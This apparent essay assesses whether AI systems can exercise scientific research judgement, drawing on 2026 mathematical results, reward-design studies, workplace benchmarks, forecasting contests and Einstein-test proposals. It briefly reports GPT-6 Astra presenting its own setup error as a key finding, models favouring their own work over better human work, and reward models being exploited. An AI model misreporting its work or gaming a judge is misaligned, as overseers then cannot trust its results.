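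Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count complete Lean certificates for 42% of the 372 results. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech et al. consider normal for mathematics at this level. Even when a proof has a Lean certificate, people still need to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians meant by the conjecture. This can be quick, because some formal statements are short. The one for another result in the release, about the Riemann zeta function, is nine lines long.

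**The minimum spanning tree algorithm (November).** A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026), by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, gives a method that finds one without random choices, in time proportional to the size of the network. The running time of the best earlier method without random choices grew only slightly faster, so the improvement matters for theory rather than practice. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes the three computer scientists as saying that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. They verified the argument themselves, then simplified and clarified it.

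### Invention or search?

These results could come from inventive hypothesis generation or from search, in which a model tries a huge number of ideas and a reliable checker picks out the few that work. Simon regarded invention itself as a kind of search, so the two can overlap. The distinction still matters because, if the success depends mostly on the checker, it will not carry over to fields without one.

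The mathematician Timothy Gowers, one of the nine who studied the unit distance result, was relieved to learn that it was a disproof. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, whereas a proof would probably have needed a major new idea. In Alon and colleagues he suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest hint that would let an expert reconstruct it. There are 2ᵏ possible hints of k bits, so an expert could find a 10-bit hint by trying about a thousand, but a 40-bit hint could take a trillion attempts. For the unit distance problem, he thinks three hints would take an expert most of the way:

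1. Look for a counterexample.
2. Generalise the best known construction.
3. Use a sequence of ever larger number systems, but keep the primes bounded.

Gowers guesses that these hints are fairly short in total, and that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related theorem about distances would need much longer ones.

Another of the nine, Will Sawin, describes an obstacle that makes simple trial and error less plausible. The most natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to choose a different number system and keep it fixed, but this gives the same result as Erdős's whichever system is used, and nothing suggests that a larger one would help. A program like BACON, which looks for signs of progress in its numbers, would have had no reason to continue. Arul Shankar, who read the model's reasoning, reports that it ran quickly through a wide range of ideas and worked methodically once it reached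 the crucial one. He concludes that current models are "capable of having original ingenious ideas".

The model also tried something that people had largely dismissed. Most experts believed Erdős was right, and Gowers says it never occurred to him to look for a counterexample. Jacob Tsimerman did look for one and thought of using ever larger number systems, but such constructions are hard to control and often fail. He suggests that AI systems may have an advantage because they can explore difficult approaches for longer without getting overwhelmed. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the right group of experts would have found the counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for it as they spent studying the model's solution, but nobody had a particular reason to assemble one.

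The Jacobian counterexample is harder to attribute to luck. In his blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao points out that for a typical map of this kind, about 1,300 coefficients of the determinant would have to be zero, but the three polynomials have only 120 adjustable coefficients each, or 360 altogether. He considers it highly unlikely that brute force would find such a map. Mathematicians later found a geometric explanation, which starts from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. The product is a cubic, which typically has three linear factors. Any of the three could have been the original linear polynomial, so three different pairs give the same product. This explanation makes the example look much less miraculous, but it doesn't show how Fable and Alpöge found it.

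Gowers predicted in May that AI would soon solve many problems in ways that are hard to explain away. The October release bears him out, since only 21% of the 372 results are counterexamples. Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for many years, said the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", unlike the standard codes in her field. Roman Sauer calls two of OpenAI's solutions "deeply creative" in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). He recognised one of his favourite tricks in both, on problems that he says could hardly be further apart. By contrast, mathematicians found the result on the zeta function astonishing, but the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

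This testimony suggests that the models do generate hypotheses, at least in mathematics, and that reliable checking lets them do so on a large scale. OpenAI's model solved 372 of about 4,000 problems, or one in 11. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result used $100 to $1,000 of computing. If the failures cost about as much, each solved problem cost between $1,100 and $11,000. At that price, a company can try nearly every problem on a list without judging which ones are promising. If each attempt instead took a year of laboratory work, the same success rate would mean 11 years of work per discovery, and research judgement would matter far more.

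The results also provide little evidence of how well AI can choose problems. Daniel Litt observes that a mathematician picks a few questions out of curiosity and tries to understand them deeply, whereas the best AI results when he wrote had come from working through whole lists of questions that people had written. Nicholas Williams notes that mathematicians first have to work out what the good conjectures are. Gowers guesses that AI will soon be good at this too.

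### Citations and expert preferences as rewards

For research that has no fast check, developers have looked for a substitute that arrives sooner or costs less. One candidate is the number of times other researchers cite a paper. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a method with three stages:

1. Pair up papers from the same field and year, one of which has many more citations than the other.
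2. Train a model, the judge, to predict from the titles and abstracts which paper in each pair has more citations.
3. Use the judge's predictions as the reward for training a second model to propose research ideas.

Pairing papers by field and year makes sense because older papers and papers in large fields collect more citations regardless of quality. Citations take years to accumulate, but once the judge has learned from old ones, it can score a new idea immediately.

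In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) use a similar reward, which they call a "noisy but scalable proxy". Their judge sees a research goal and an idea for reaching it. If the same judge both trained and graded the model, the model could learn the judge's quirks and only appear to improve, so they graded it separately by comparing its ideas with historical ideas for the same goal, giving weight to how well cited those were. The model trained with reinforcement learning consistently produced ideas with higher estimated impact than the original model or one that had only imitated examples.

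This shows that the training changed the ideas in the intended direction. But "estimated impact" is a prediction about citations, so it doesn't show that the ideas work when somebody tries them.

Citations are also a misleading measure of quality in some important cases. Mendel's paper had little influence for 34 years, so a judge trained on citations in 1890 would have learned to give work like his a low score. Titles and abstracts cause a different problem. Authors write them after finishing the work and usually mention the results, so a judge that reads them is partly rating outcomes rather than ideas.

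Even an unbiased judge becomes less reliable when a model optimises against it. Suppose the judge's score is an idea's true worth plus a random error, and the two vary in the same way around their averages, independently of each other. If an idea scores 4 points above average, its expected worth is only 2 points above average, because half of its lead is expected to come from error. Reinforcement learning can make this worse, since it also rewards a model for finding the kinds of idea that the judge overrates.

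Developers can ask experts instead of counting citations. *TIGER* (2026), for example, uses researchers' taste to generate ideas tailored to them. An expert can give an opinion in minutes, even on an idea that nobody has tried. But experts are expensive, and they share blind spots. Before May 2026, for instance, most experts would have advised against looking for a counterexample in the unit distance problem, so a model trained on their opinions would probably have learned to avoid the approach that worked.

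### Past science as training data

Developers could also avoid the delay by using historical cases, where the results are already known even though they may have taken a century to arrive. They could show a model what scientists knew at some date, ask it which idea to pursue, and reward it according to what happened later.

Patel raised a version of this proposal with Michael Nielsen. Patel suggested that if the preferences that guided good scientists, such as a taste for simple theories, are consistent across periods and fields, developers could build them into AI even without a verification loop. Nielsen answered that science gets stuck where the old methods no longer apply. Scientists try what worked before first, so the problems that remain tend to need a different approach. For example, astronomers searched for Vulcan by repeating the strategy that had found Neptune.

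Newton is another example of why it is risky to learn from a great scientist's habits. In their conversation, Patel quotes the economist John Maynard Keynes, who studied Newton's unpublished papers on alchemy and theology and found the same careful learning and accurate method as in his physics. A model that imitated how Newton worked could have ended up doing either physics or alchemy and theology.

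The historical record contains few scientific revolutions, and it rarely shows what would have happened if scientists had pursued an idea they rejected. An ordinary language model's training data also includes the outcomes of most of the famous cases. Developers can avoid this last problem by using models trained only on old text, or simulated worlds whose laws appear in no model's training data.

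### Transfer from fields with good checks

The remaining proposal is to train models in mathematics and programming and hope that the skills carry over to the rest of science. There is some reason to expect they will, because checking a finished proof indirectly rewards all the decisions that led to it, including which ideas to pursue and which to drop. The unit distance model showed this kind of research judgement on a small scale when it picked out the crucial idea and stayed with it, and nobody needed to score that step separately.

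But the October papers show that a model can become very good at what a checker rewards while remaining poor at closely related skills. Lean accepts a valid proof however badly the paper explains it. Moshkovitz called the Unique Games paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help", and found many of its citations irrelevant. Shankar thought the unit distance proof was quite well written, but people had used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to improve the writing. If skill at proving theorems does not reliably carry over to explaining them, it may not carry over to judging hypotheses in biology.

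Wood also warns that it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct argument. A proof checker solves this problem in mathematics, but most of science has no equivalent. The persistence that helped with the unit distance problem could therefore be a handicap in science. A model that spends hours on an unlikely proof loses only those hours if the idea is wrong, because the proof will fail the check. In science, experiments may not force a researcher to abandon a wrong idea, and none ever forced Michelson to give up the ether.

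## How AI systems do at research judgement compared with other work

If slow feedback holds machines back in science, a model should do better at work that a program can check than at work that needs research judgement. Several groups have tested the same models on both kinds of work, and most of their results fit this prediction. But models also struggle with open-ended work outside research, and they have caught up with professionals at forecasting, which depends heavily on judgement.

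### Models graded as employees

Epoch AI tested six leading models on its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round, which had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model received a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would, and had one attempt at each task with no human help. A score of 100% would mean the work met every standard Epoch sets for its staff.

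*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the earlier round, averaging 65% each. The November round included newer versions of both. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor when they analysed a data centre.

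In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a problem for any plan to have models judge each other's research.

In an example of poor judgement from October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Warren and Marshall would have made a similar mistake if they had taken their first 34 failed cultures as proof that the bacteria don't grow in a laboratory dish.

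In tests by Hong and colleagues, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that somebody could run.

The averages are hard to interpret as a measure of progress towards automation. A model may get its 65% by meeting the easier requirements, with work that Epoch would still have to reject or revise. Epoch also dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time. If the testers keep removing tasks that models have mastered, the average will stay low even as models take over more of the work. The test is also small, with 11 tasks from a single organisation.

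### Tasks that are hard to score

METR's tests support the same conclusion. Its measure of task length, the time horizon, had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it doubles about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried them.

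METR also included tasks that are hard to score automatically. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, but METR's researchers considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Designing a useful test is close to real research judgement, since it means deciding what is worth measuring. But a task that every model fails doesn't show how close any of them came, because nearly adequate designs and hopeless ones both count as failures. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, so part of the gap may close with time.

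The exact time horizons are less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long each task takes a person. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in those times as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

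Another METR experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), measured how much models help people. Participants had eight hours of active work to make a model-training program run faster, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. With Fable 5, they needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The experiment was a pilot, and participants were given a goal that was easy to measure instead of having to decide what was worth working on.

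### Who steers the work inside AI companies

In October 2026, 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute. AI already wrote most of the company's production code, so people were no longer there mainly to type. But a person might step in to choose what to build, to correct a mistake, or to supply information the model couldn't access. Only the first of these is clearly judgement about what is worth doing, and most code changes are not research, so the 88% is not a direct measure of the judgement AI lacks.

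Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark results greatly overstate what models do in real work. He compared the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with estimates on METR's scale. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He derived the estimates from the models' scores on other benchmarks, so the conversion could explain part of the difference. A large difference is still plausible, because METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a company's work often doesn't.

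AI can speed up research a lot while people keep making the main decisions. Newsroom America mentions another METR study, a heavily redacted one from November, which claimed that AI might be doubling the rate of AI progress at Anthropic. Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up the month before. Even if AI is doubling the rate of progress, that doesn't mean models have good research judgement, because a scientist whose experiments take half as long can make more decisions in the same time.

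### Contest questions and research questions

OpenAI's benchmark *FrontierScience*, released in December 2025, has two parts. The olympiad part has 100 short-answer questions in the style of the international science olympiads. The research part has 60 questions, written by scientists with doctorates and based on the kind of smaller problem that comes up during a research project. GPT-5.2, one of OpenAI's models at the time, scored 77% on the olympiad part and 25% on the research part. Newer models have probably improved on both.

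Some of this difference comes from the grading. An olympiad answer is a number, a formula or a phrase, marked right or wrong. A research answer earns up to 10 points against a list of criteria and counts as correct with at least 7, so a model that earned 6 points on every question would score 0%. The research questions also come with the problem already chosen, and they test long chains of scientific reasoning more than research judgement. OpenAI acknowledges that the benchmark leaves out much of what scientists do, including coming up with new hypotheses.

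### Open-ended work outside research

Most of these comparisons are between research and coding, mathematics or examinations, which have clear answers. Finding out whether research is unusually hard to automate also requires comparing it with other work that lacks clear answers.

For comparison, the Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and audio. Human evaluators decide whether a paying client would accept the result. When the benchmark came out, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects acceptably. By July 2026, Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

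That is still a low score for work that involves no scientific discovery. Some projects need visual or software skills that models lack, so poor judgement is only one explanation. But Epoch saw something similar in graphic design. Even with many examples of Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 produced a chart too crowded to communicate well, while an Epoch designer made a simple one.

Models may therefore be weak at any work where nobody can define a good result in advance. If so, research judgement would be harder to automate than programming, but not clearly harder than design.

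### Ideas before and after anyone tries them

Several studies assess research ideas more directly, and the best-known early result favoured AI. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited more than 100 researchers who work on language models and related topics. Of these, 49 wrote one idea each, and 79 reviewed ideas without knowing who or what had produced them. The AI ideas came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a language model rewrote all the ideas in the same style so that the writing would not reveal their source.

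The reviewers gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. They rated the AI ideas slightly lower for feasibility, but that difference could have been due to chance. The human ideas were probably not the participants' best, since most people came up with theirs on the spot. The AI ideas also needed a lot of filtering, because all but about 200 of the 4,000 that the system generated on each topic were near-duplicates.

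In the follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), the researchers randomly assigned ideas from the first study to 43 people, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and wrote a short paper about it. Other experts then reviewed the papers blind. Scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty and expected effectiveness. The AI ideas lost their lead, and on many measures the human ideas scored higher.

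This result is usually, and correctly, cited as a weakness of AI ideas. It also shows a flaw in human research judgement, because the first group of reviewers preferred the AI ideas and that preference did not hold up.

### A narrower range of ideas

A single reviewer can't see whether a model keeps proposing the same kind of idea. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) looked for this repetition in a much larger sample. They used a language model to extract the main idea from each of 11,683 papers, drawn from three machine learning conferences and the journal *Nature Communications*, and identified four to eight earlier works that had probably led to each paper. They then gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those earlier works, and each model proposed an idea of its own.

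Another language model sorted all the ideas into seven categories by the kind of gap they addressed, such as a contradiction, a missing explanation or a lack of evidence. "Bridge" ideas, motivated by the need to connect separate lines of work, made up 12.1% of the human ideas and 47.1% to 64.2% of the AI ideas, depending on the model. Combining existing methods was the main approach in 5.1% of the human ideas and 22.5% to 38.7% of the AI ideas. Even for the model closest to the human pattern, more than a third of the ideas would have to change category to match it.

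The models' ideas differed from those in the human papers mainly in variety, and not necessarily in precision. On a scale from 0 to 3 for how precisely an idea identifies the obstacle to be overcome, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 2.60 and the human papers scored 2.56.

The study's design probably exaggerates that difference. The models were told to find research gaps across a handful of papers, which is close to telling them to propose ideas that bridge those papers. The human researchers had their own data, failed experiments and conversations with colleagues, and no one had told them to start from those papers. A fairer comparison would give people the same abstracts and instructions. The study also can't show that bridging ideas are worse. But its results fit other evidence that models' ideas tend to converge, and a laboratory that took all its ideas from one model would probably neglect many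 kinds of research.

### Comparing proposals with what researchers did next

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, judged models' research proposals against what whole research communities later chose to work on. They collected the literature of four areas of AI research up to the end of 2025 and had models search it and write more than 90,000 proposals. They then compared the proposals with the papers that people in the same areas published from January to August 2026.

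A language model broke each idea into parts, including its problem, motivation, approach and research plan, and checked whether any similar proposal shared them. Rare matches count for more. In machine learning systems, for example, 43% of the human papers shared a motivation with another human paper, but only 4% shared an approach. Each part has a weight of −log₂ of its share:

motivation: −log₂(0.43) ≈ 1.2

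approach: −log₂(0.04) ≈ 4.6

A matching approach counts almost four times as much as a matching motivation. The human standard is the score the 2026 papers get when compared with each other. On average, the models reached 18% of that score for ideas and 26% for the literature they cited.

The initial comparison is unfair to the models because each wrote sets of 300 proposals, while the communities had published between 1,136 and 5,188 papers, and a larger set is more likely to contain a match. Zhong and colleagues tested the effect of set size by having two models write as many proposals as there were papers. The models' scores rose slowly and levelled off well below the human level.

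They also asked 11 experienced reviewers to rate 96 proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers blind, on scales from 0 to 100. The proposals scored only 4 points lower than the papers for presentation, but 20 points lower for expected success. The reviewers' ratings and the matching scores disagree badly about which model is best:

| | Ideas matched, machine learning systems | Overall rating by reviewers | Expected success |
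|---|---|---|---|
| **2026 papers** | 13.6% | 49 | 71 |
| **Llama 4 Scout** | 6.0% | 23 | 36 |
| **DeepSeek-V4-Flash** | 0.9% | 47 | 62 |

(The models' matching scores come from the version of the test in which they could read each other's earlier proposals.)

Llama 4 Scout, the oldest model in the study, matched the most human ideas but received the worst reviews. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched hardly any and came close to the papers in overall rating. Each model's ratings rest on 16 proposals, but the difference between these two is large. The number of matches is probably not a very good measure of research judgement, since it ranks the weakest model first. Perhaps vague or obvious proposals are more likely to resemble later published work.

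Zhong and colleagues conclude that models have more trouble turning research directions into concrete approaches than finding directions in the first place. The trouble with concrete approaches is well supported and agrees with what Epoch saw. It is more doubtful that finding directions is the smaller problem. In one comparison, the human papers on automated research covered 200 different tasks. DeepSeek's proposals covered 192 when the researchers assigned the topics, but only 36 when the model chose its own. Choosing what to work on was therefore a serious weakness too, at least for that model.

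The proposals that resembled no human paper got the lowest ratings for expected success, which Zhong and colleagues take as a sign that they were weak ideas rather than overlooked opportunities. They are probably right about most of them. But reviewers also tend to doubt ideas that nobody in their field is pursuing, and gastroenterologists in 1979 would have given a low score to a proposal about Warren's bacteria. Published papers have another advantage because they describe projects that people managed to finish. The blinding was also imperfect, since reviewers correctly identified AI proposals 86% of the time, though they also guessed that 39% of the real papers came from an AI.

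None of the six models was among the strongest available when the study came out in November 2026, and several were small, cheap versions. The results are therefore stronger evidence of a weakness in ordinary models than of a limit on the best ones.

### Forecasting as a comparison

Forecasters also have to weigh incomplete evidence before the outcome is known, and no program can check a forecast when it is made. If judgement under uncertainty were the main obstacle for machines, they should be bad at forecasting too.

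Until recently they were. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the same questions. It scores the difference with a logarithm:

score = 100 × ln(professionals' probability for what happened ÷ bots' probability for what happened)

In spring 2025, professional forecasters led the bots by about 20 points per question. If the bots gave the actual outcome a 50% probability, a 20-point lead means the professionals gave it about 61%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a lead of only 0.26 points on questions from May to August 2026, equivalent to the professionals giving 50.1% in the same example. That lead is too small to distinguish from chance.

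This is good evidence that language models can exercise good judgement under uncertainty. It also shows that a gap can mostly close within a year, as this one did.

But forecasting is easier to learn than research judgement. People write the questions and list the possible answers. Most questions resolve within months, so there are thousands of past questions with known outcomes to practise on, and every forecast gets a score. A scientist who turns down a project usually never finds out what it would have produced. The bots' success therefore fits the view that a lack of feedback is the real obstacle, because forecasting is a kind of judgement with plenty of feedback.

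Forecasting skill should still help with part of research judgement. Choosing a project well requires estimating how likely it is to succeed, which is a forecast, and how much success would matter, which usually nobody can score. Suppose one project has a 90% chance of a result worth 1 unit and another has a 5% chance of a result worth 100. The expected values are 0.9 and 5, so the second project is the better choice, although a good forecaster would predict that it will probably fail. An AI system could become excellent at estimating a project's chance of success while remaining poor at estimating how much that success would matter.

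### Whether experts agree enough to be the standard

Most of these studies use human experts as the standard, and experts often disagree about research. In 2014 the organisers of a leading machine learning conference, now called NeurIPS, sent 166 submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report that the committees disagreed about 43 of them, or 26%. That sounds like reasonable agreement until one considers that each committee accepted only about 22.5% of papers. Two committees that accepted papers at random would have disagreed about

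2 × 0.225 × 0.775 ≈ 35%

of them. The reviewers' expertise removed only about a quarter of the disagreement that pure chance would produce. About half of the papers that one committee accepted would have been rejected by the other.

Agreement was even lower in the first study by Si and colleagues, where reviewers judged only ideas. When the researchers used half of the reviewers to pick out the best and worst ideas, the other half agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best AI judge they tried agreed with the reviewers 53% of the time.

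A simple model shows what such figures can hide. Suppose each human verdict is right with probability q, independently of the others. Two verdicts agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.56

which gives a q of about 0.67. A perfect judge would then agree with the reviewers only 67% of the time, because they would be wrong in the remaining cases. The AI judge's 53% would mean that it was right about 60% of the time. On this scale, the whole distance between guessing and perfection is 17 percentage points, and a model that was better than the experts could easily look mediocre.

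Disagreement matters less when researchers compare averages. If reviewers' errors are random, they mostly cancel out over 96 proposals and 96 papers, so the 20-point difference in expected success in *IdeaTaste* is unlikely to be noise. But averaging doesn't remove errors that reviewers share, such as a distrust of unfamiliar ideas or of anything that reads as if an AI wrote it.

Nearly any researcher would say that GPT-6 Astra should have noticed its own setup error, so expert opinion is a good standard for that kind of mistake. It is much less reliable for telling a good idea from a great one. Cortes and Lawrence found that reviewers' scores for papers accepted by the 2014 conference had no correlation with how often other researchers later cited them, though there was some correlation for rejected papers.

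The alternative is to judge ideas by what happens when people carry them out, as Si and colleagues did in their second study. Testing 43 ideas this way took 43 people more than 100 hours each, or over two years of full-time work for one person.

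## Models trained only on old text and the Einstein test

Judging ideas by their results is quicker with old discoveries, because researchers already know which ideas succeeded. An Einstein test gives an AI system only what people knew before one such discovery.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed the best-known version of this test at the Indian Institute of Science in February 2026. He would train a system with a knowledge cutoff of 1911 and see whether it could develop general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He thought that today's systems clearly couldn't do this and that success was still "a few years away", according to the transcript (IISc, *FIRESIDE CHAT*, 2026). He meant the test as a measure of artificial general intelligence, which he defines as a system with all the cognitive abilities people have. He also called scientific taste probably the hardest thing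 for machines to imitate, and said they would need to do experiments to acquire it.

The 1911 cutoff makes Hassabis's test easier than it sounds. Einstein had the idea behind the equivalence principle in 1907 and published a paper based on it in 1911. A system trained on everything in print by the end of 1911 would already have the step that Zahavy considers the real jump. With a cutoff of 1906, the system would have to take that step itself, and with a cutoff of 1900 it would have to discover special relativity first.

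### How the test would work

*The Einstein Test* (2025) had already proposed rediscovery as a test, and argued that success would be a strong sign of superintelligence. A version of the proposal published in May 2026 turns the idea into a procedure:

1. The developers give the testing team their system's design and training method.
2. An expert committee chooses a discovery that the developers don't know about in advance. It assembles a dataset of everything people knew before that discovery, which the system can learn from and consult later.
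3. The testing team describes the problem that scientists faced at the time, without pointing towards the solution.
4. The system can ask for experiments. The experts supply the results if the experiment was possible at the time. If it wasn't, they say so, and the system can design a different one, which the experts must then arrange.

The test ends when the system announces a solution or gives up. The system passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical discovery, or better.

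The secret choice in the second step prevents developers from building a system that is good only at relativity. It also makes the test expensive, because each discovery has its own cutoff and needs a newly trained model. The fourth step tests experimental design as well as theory. For example, a system trying to repeat Warren and Marshall's discovery would have to request biopsies and propose leaving the cultures in the incubator longer than usual.

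The rule for ending the test is too strict, since a system fails as soon as it insists that a wrong answer is right. Einstein would have failed in 1913, when he and Grossmann published the wrong equations. A fairer rule would let the system keep correcting itself until a time limit. The proposal doesn't specify time limits or how many discoveries a system should have to make.

### Hints and hindsight

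The third step is harder than it looks. The proposal warns testers not to emphasise facts whose importance became clear only later, but its own example for special relativity does something similar. It suggests asking the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. Time dilation is a consequence of special relativity that nobody measured until decades after 1905, so the question would give the system part of the answer.

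By Gowers's measure of hints, a prompt that merely singles out one of 1,000 known facts could save the system up to 1,000 attempts.

*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests giving the system observations from before relativity and a set of "consistency constraints". A weak system may need the constraints. But Einstein and Grossmann had to draw up their own list of conditions, and they misapplied one, so testers who supply the list do some of the system's work. They could instead provide the whole literature and ask what is wrong with current physics, but the system might then work on a different problem, for which the testers would have no historical answer to compare with its solution.

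Hindsight also affects the choice of problem. Testers choose problems that turned out to have revolutionary solutions, so a system in the test can assume that each problem is solvable and worth years of effort. The original researchers had to work this out for themselves, which took research judgement. A system could also do well by always proposing something radical. If it rejected Newton's law whenever a planet strayed from its predicted path, it would be on the right track with Mercury but wrong about Uranus.

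Testers could reduce this problem by mixing in cases with ordinary answers. They might give the system the astronomy of 1911 and also that of 1845, when the right response to the irregularities in Uranus's orbit was to look for another planet. A system that gave the right kind of answer in both cases would have shown some skill at theory choice.

### Telling a modern model to forget

Telling an existing model to ignore everything after 1911 would be much cheaper than training a new one on old text. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested such instructions on three models. The instructions worked about 82.5% of the time for questions directly about a later fact, but only 19.2% of the time when later knowledge affected the answer indirectly. For example, a model told to ignore everything after 2018 should answer that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, because nobody in 2018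 knew about the pandemic that would delay them until 2021.

A scientific discovery is more like the Olympics question. A model could avoid the word "relativity" while its training still biases it towards the assumptions that turned out to work.

Better prompts help somewhat. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models restate their cutoff date and recall relevant facts, with dates, before answering. On indirect questions, this raised the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 51% to 66%. Asking it to think step by step lowered the rate to 25%, perhaps because the reasoning brought in later facts. Even with the best prompt, another model, Llama 3.3, failed about 10% of the time on the simple question of whether a certain historical event had ever happened.

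The evidence on reasoning is mixed, however. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason, succeeded on about 70% of the indirect questions, compared with about 14% for DeepSeek-V3, a model without that training. These studies count an instruction as successful when the model changes its answer appropriately, but later knowledge may still influence the model even when its answer changes.

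In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can ignore what they know when making forecasts. They gave nine models 477 forecasting questions and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. Some of the questions had been settled before the models' real training cutoffs and others after. If the instruction had worked, the models would have been equally accurate on both kinds, but it closed only 48% of the gap between them.

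The later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. They used the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose cutoff was in September 2024, scored 0.204. On questions whose answers neither model could have known, DeepSeek did slightly worse (0.23 against 0.21). Its advantage on the 2024 questions therefore almost certainly came from knowledge it was supposed to ignore.

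Reading the models' reasoning would not have revealed this, because more than 98% of the written reasoning mentioned nothing from after the pretended cutoff. The models trained to reason also had larger gaps than the others. The instruction closed the most of the gap on business questions (91%) and the least on politics (33%). The difference may reflect how much people write about each subject, in which case relativity would be among the hardest things for a model to ignore.

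Developers can also train a model to forget specific knowledge, but a little more training can often bring it back, as *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) notes. A model that never had the knowledge is much safer to use for the Einstein test.

### What vintage models can do

A vintage model is a language model trained from scratch only on text from before a historical date. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe one with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of mostly English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and scientific journals. They chose that date because older works are out of copyright in the United States.

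*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has an earlier cutoff. The model has 7.2 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. Michael Hla's GPT-1900 is smaller, with 3.3 billion parameters and 22 billion training tokens from before 1900.

Only two of these models could be given Hassabis's test. Talkie's training text includes writing from after 1915, when general relativity became famous, so it would have to be tested on later discoveries or inventions. Levine and colleagues suggest Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, and the 1942 patent for the photocopying process, but they don't report testing any of these.

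Hla's project, Machina Mirabilis, attempted Einstein's kind of discovery. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* describes the method as withholding relativity, giving the model earlier observations, and checking whether it invents similar principles. But Hla used modern models to supply answers for the later stage of training, which teaches a model to respond to questions, and to judge GPT-1900's ideas about physics. Both uses could have influenced the result.

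A judge that knows the right theory can easily read too much into a vague answer. Suppose a model trained only on text up to 1900 writes that light consists of separate portions. This might be a first step toward quantum theory, or the model might be repeating the old particle theory of light. A stricter judge would ask for an equation, or for a prediction that the older theory does not make.

There is also reason to doubt that GPT-1900 could have understood such an idea. Luo and colleagues gave several models two sets of multiple-choice science questions from school tests, and asked them about events before their cutoffs:

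| Model | Latest training text | Parameters | Easier science questions | Harder science questions | Earlier events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-1900** | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 37% | 24% | 6% |
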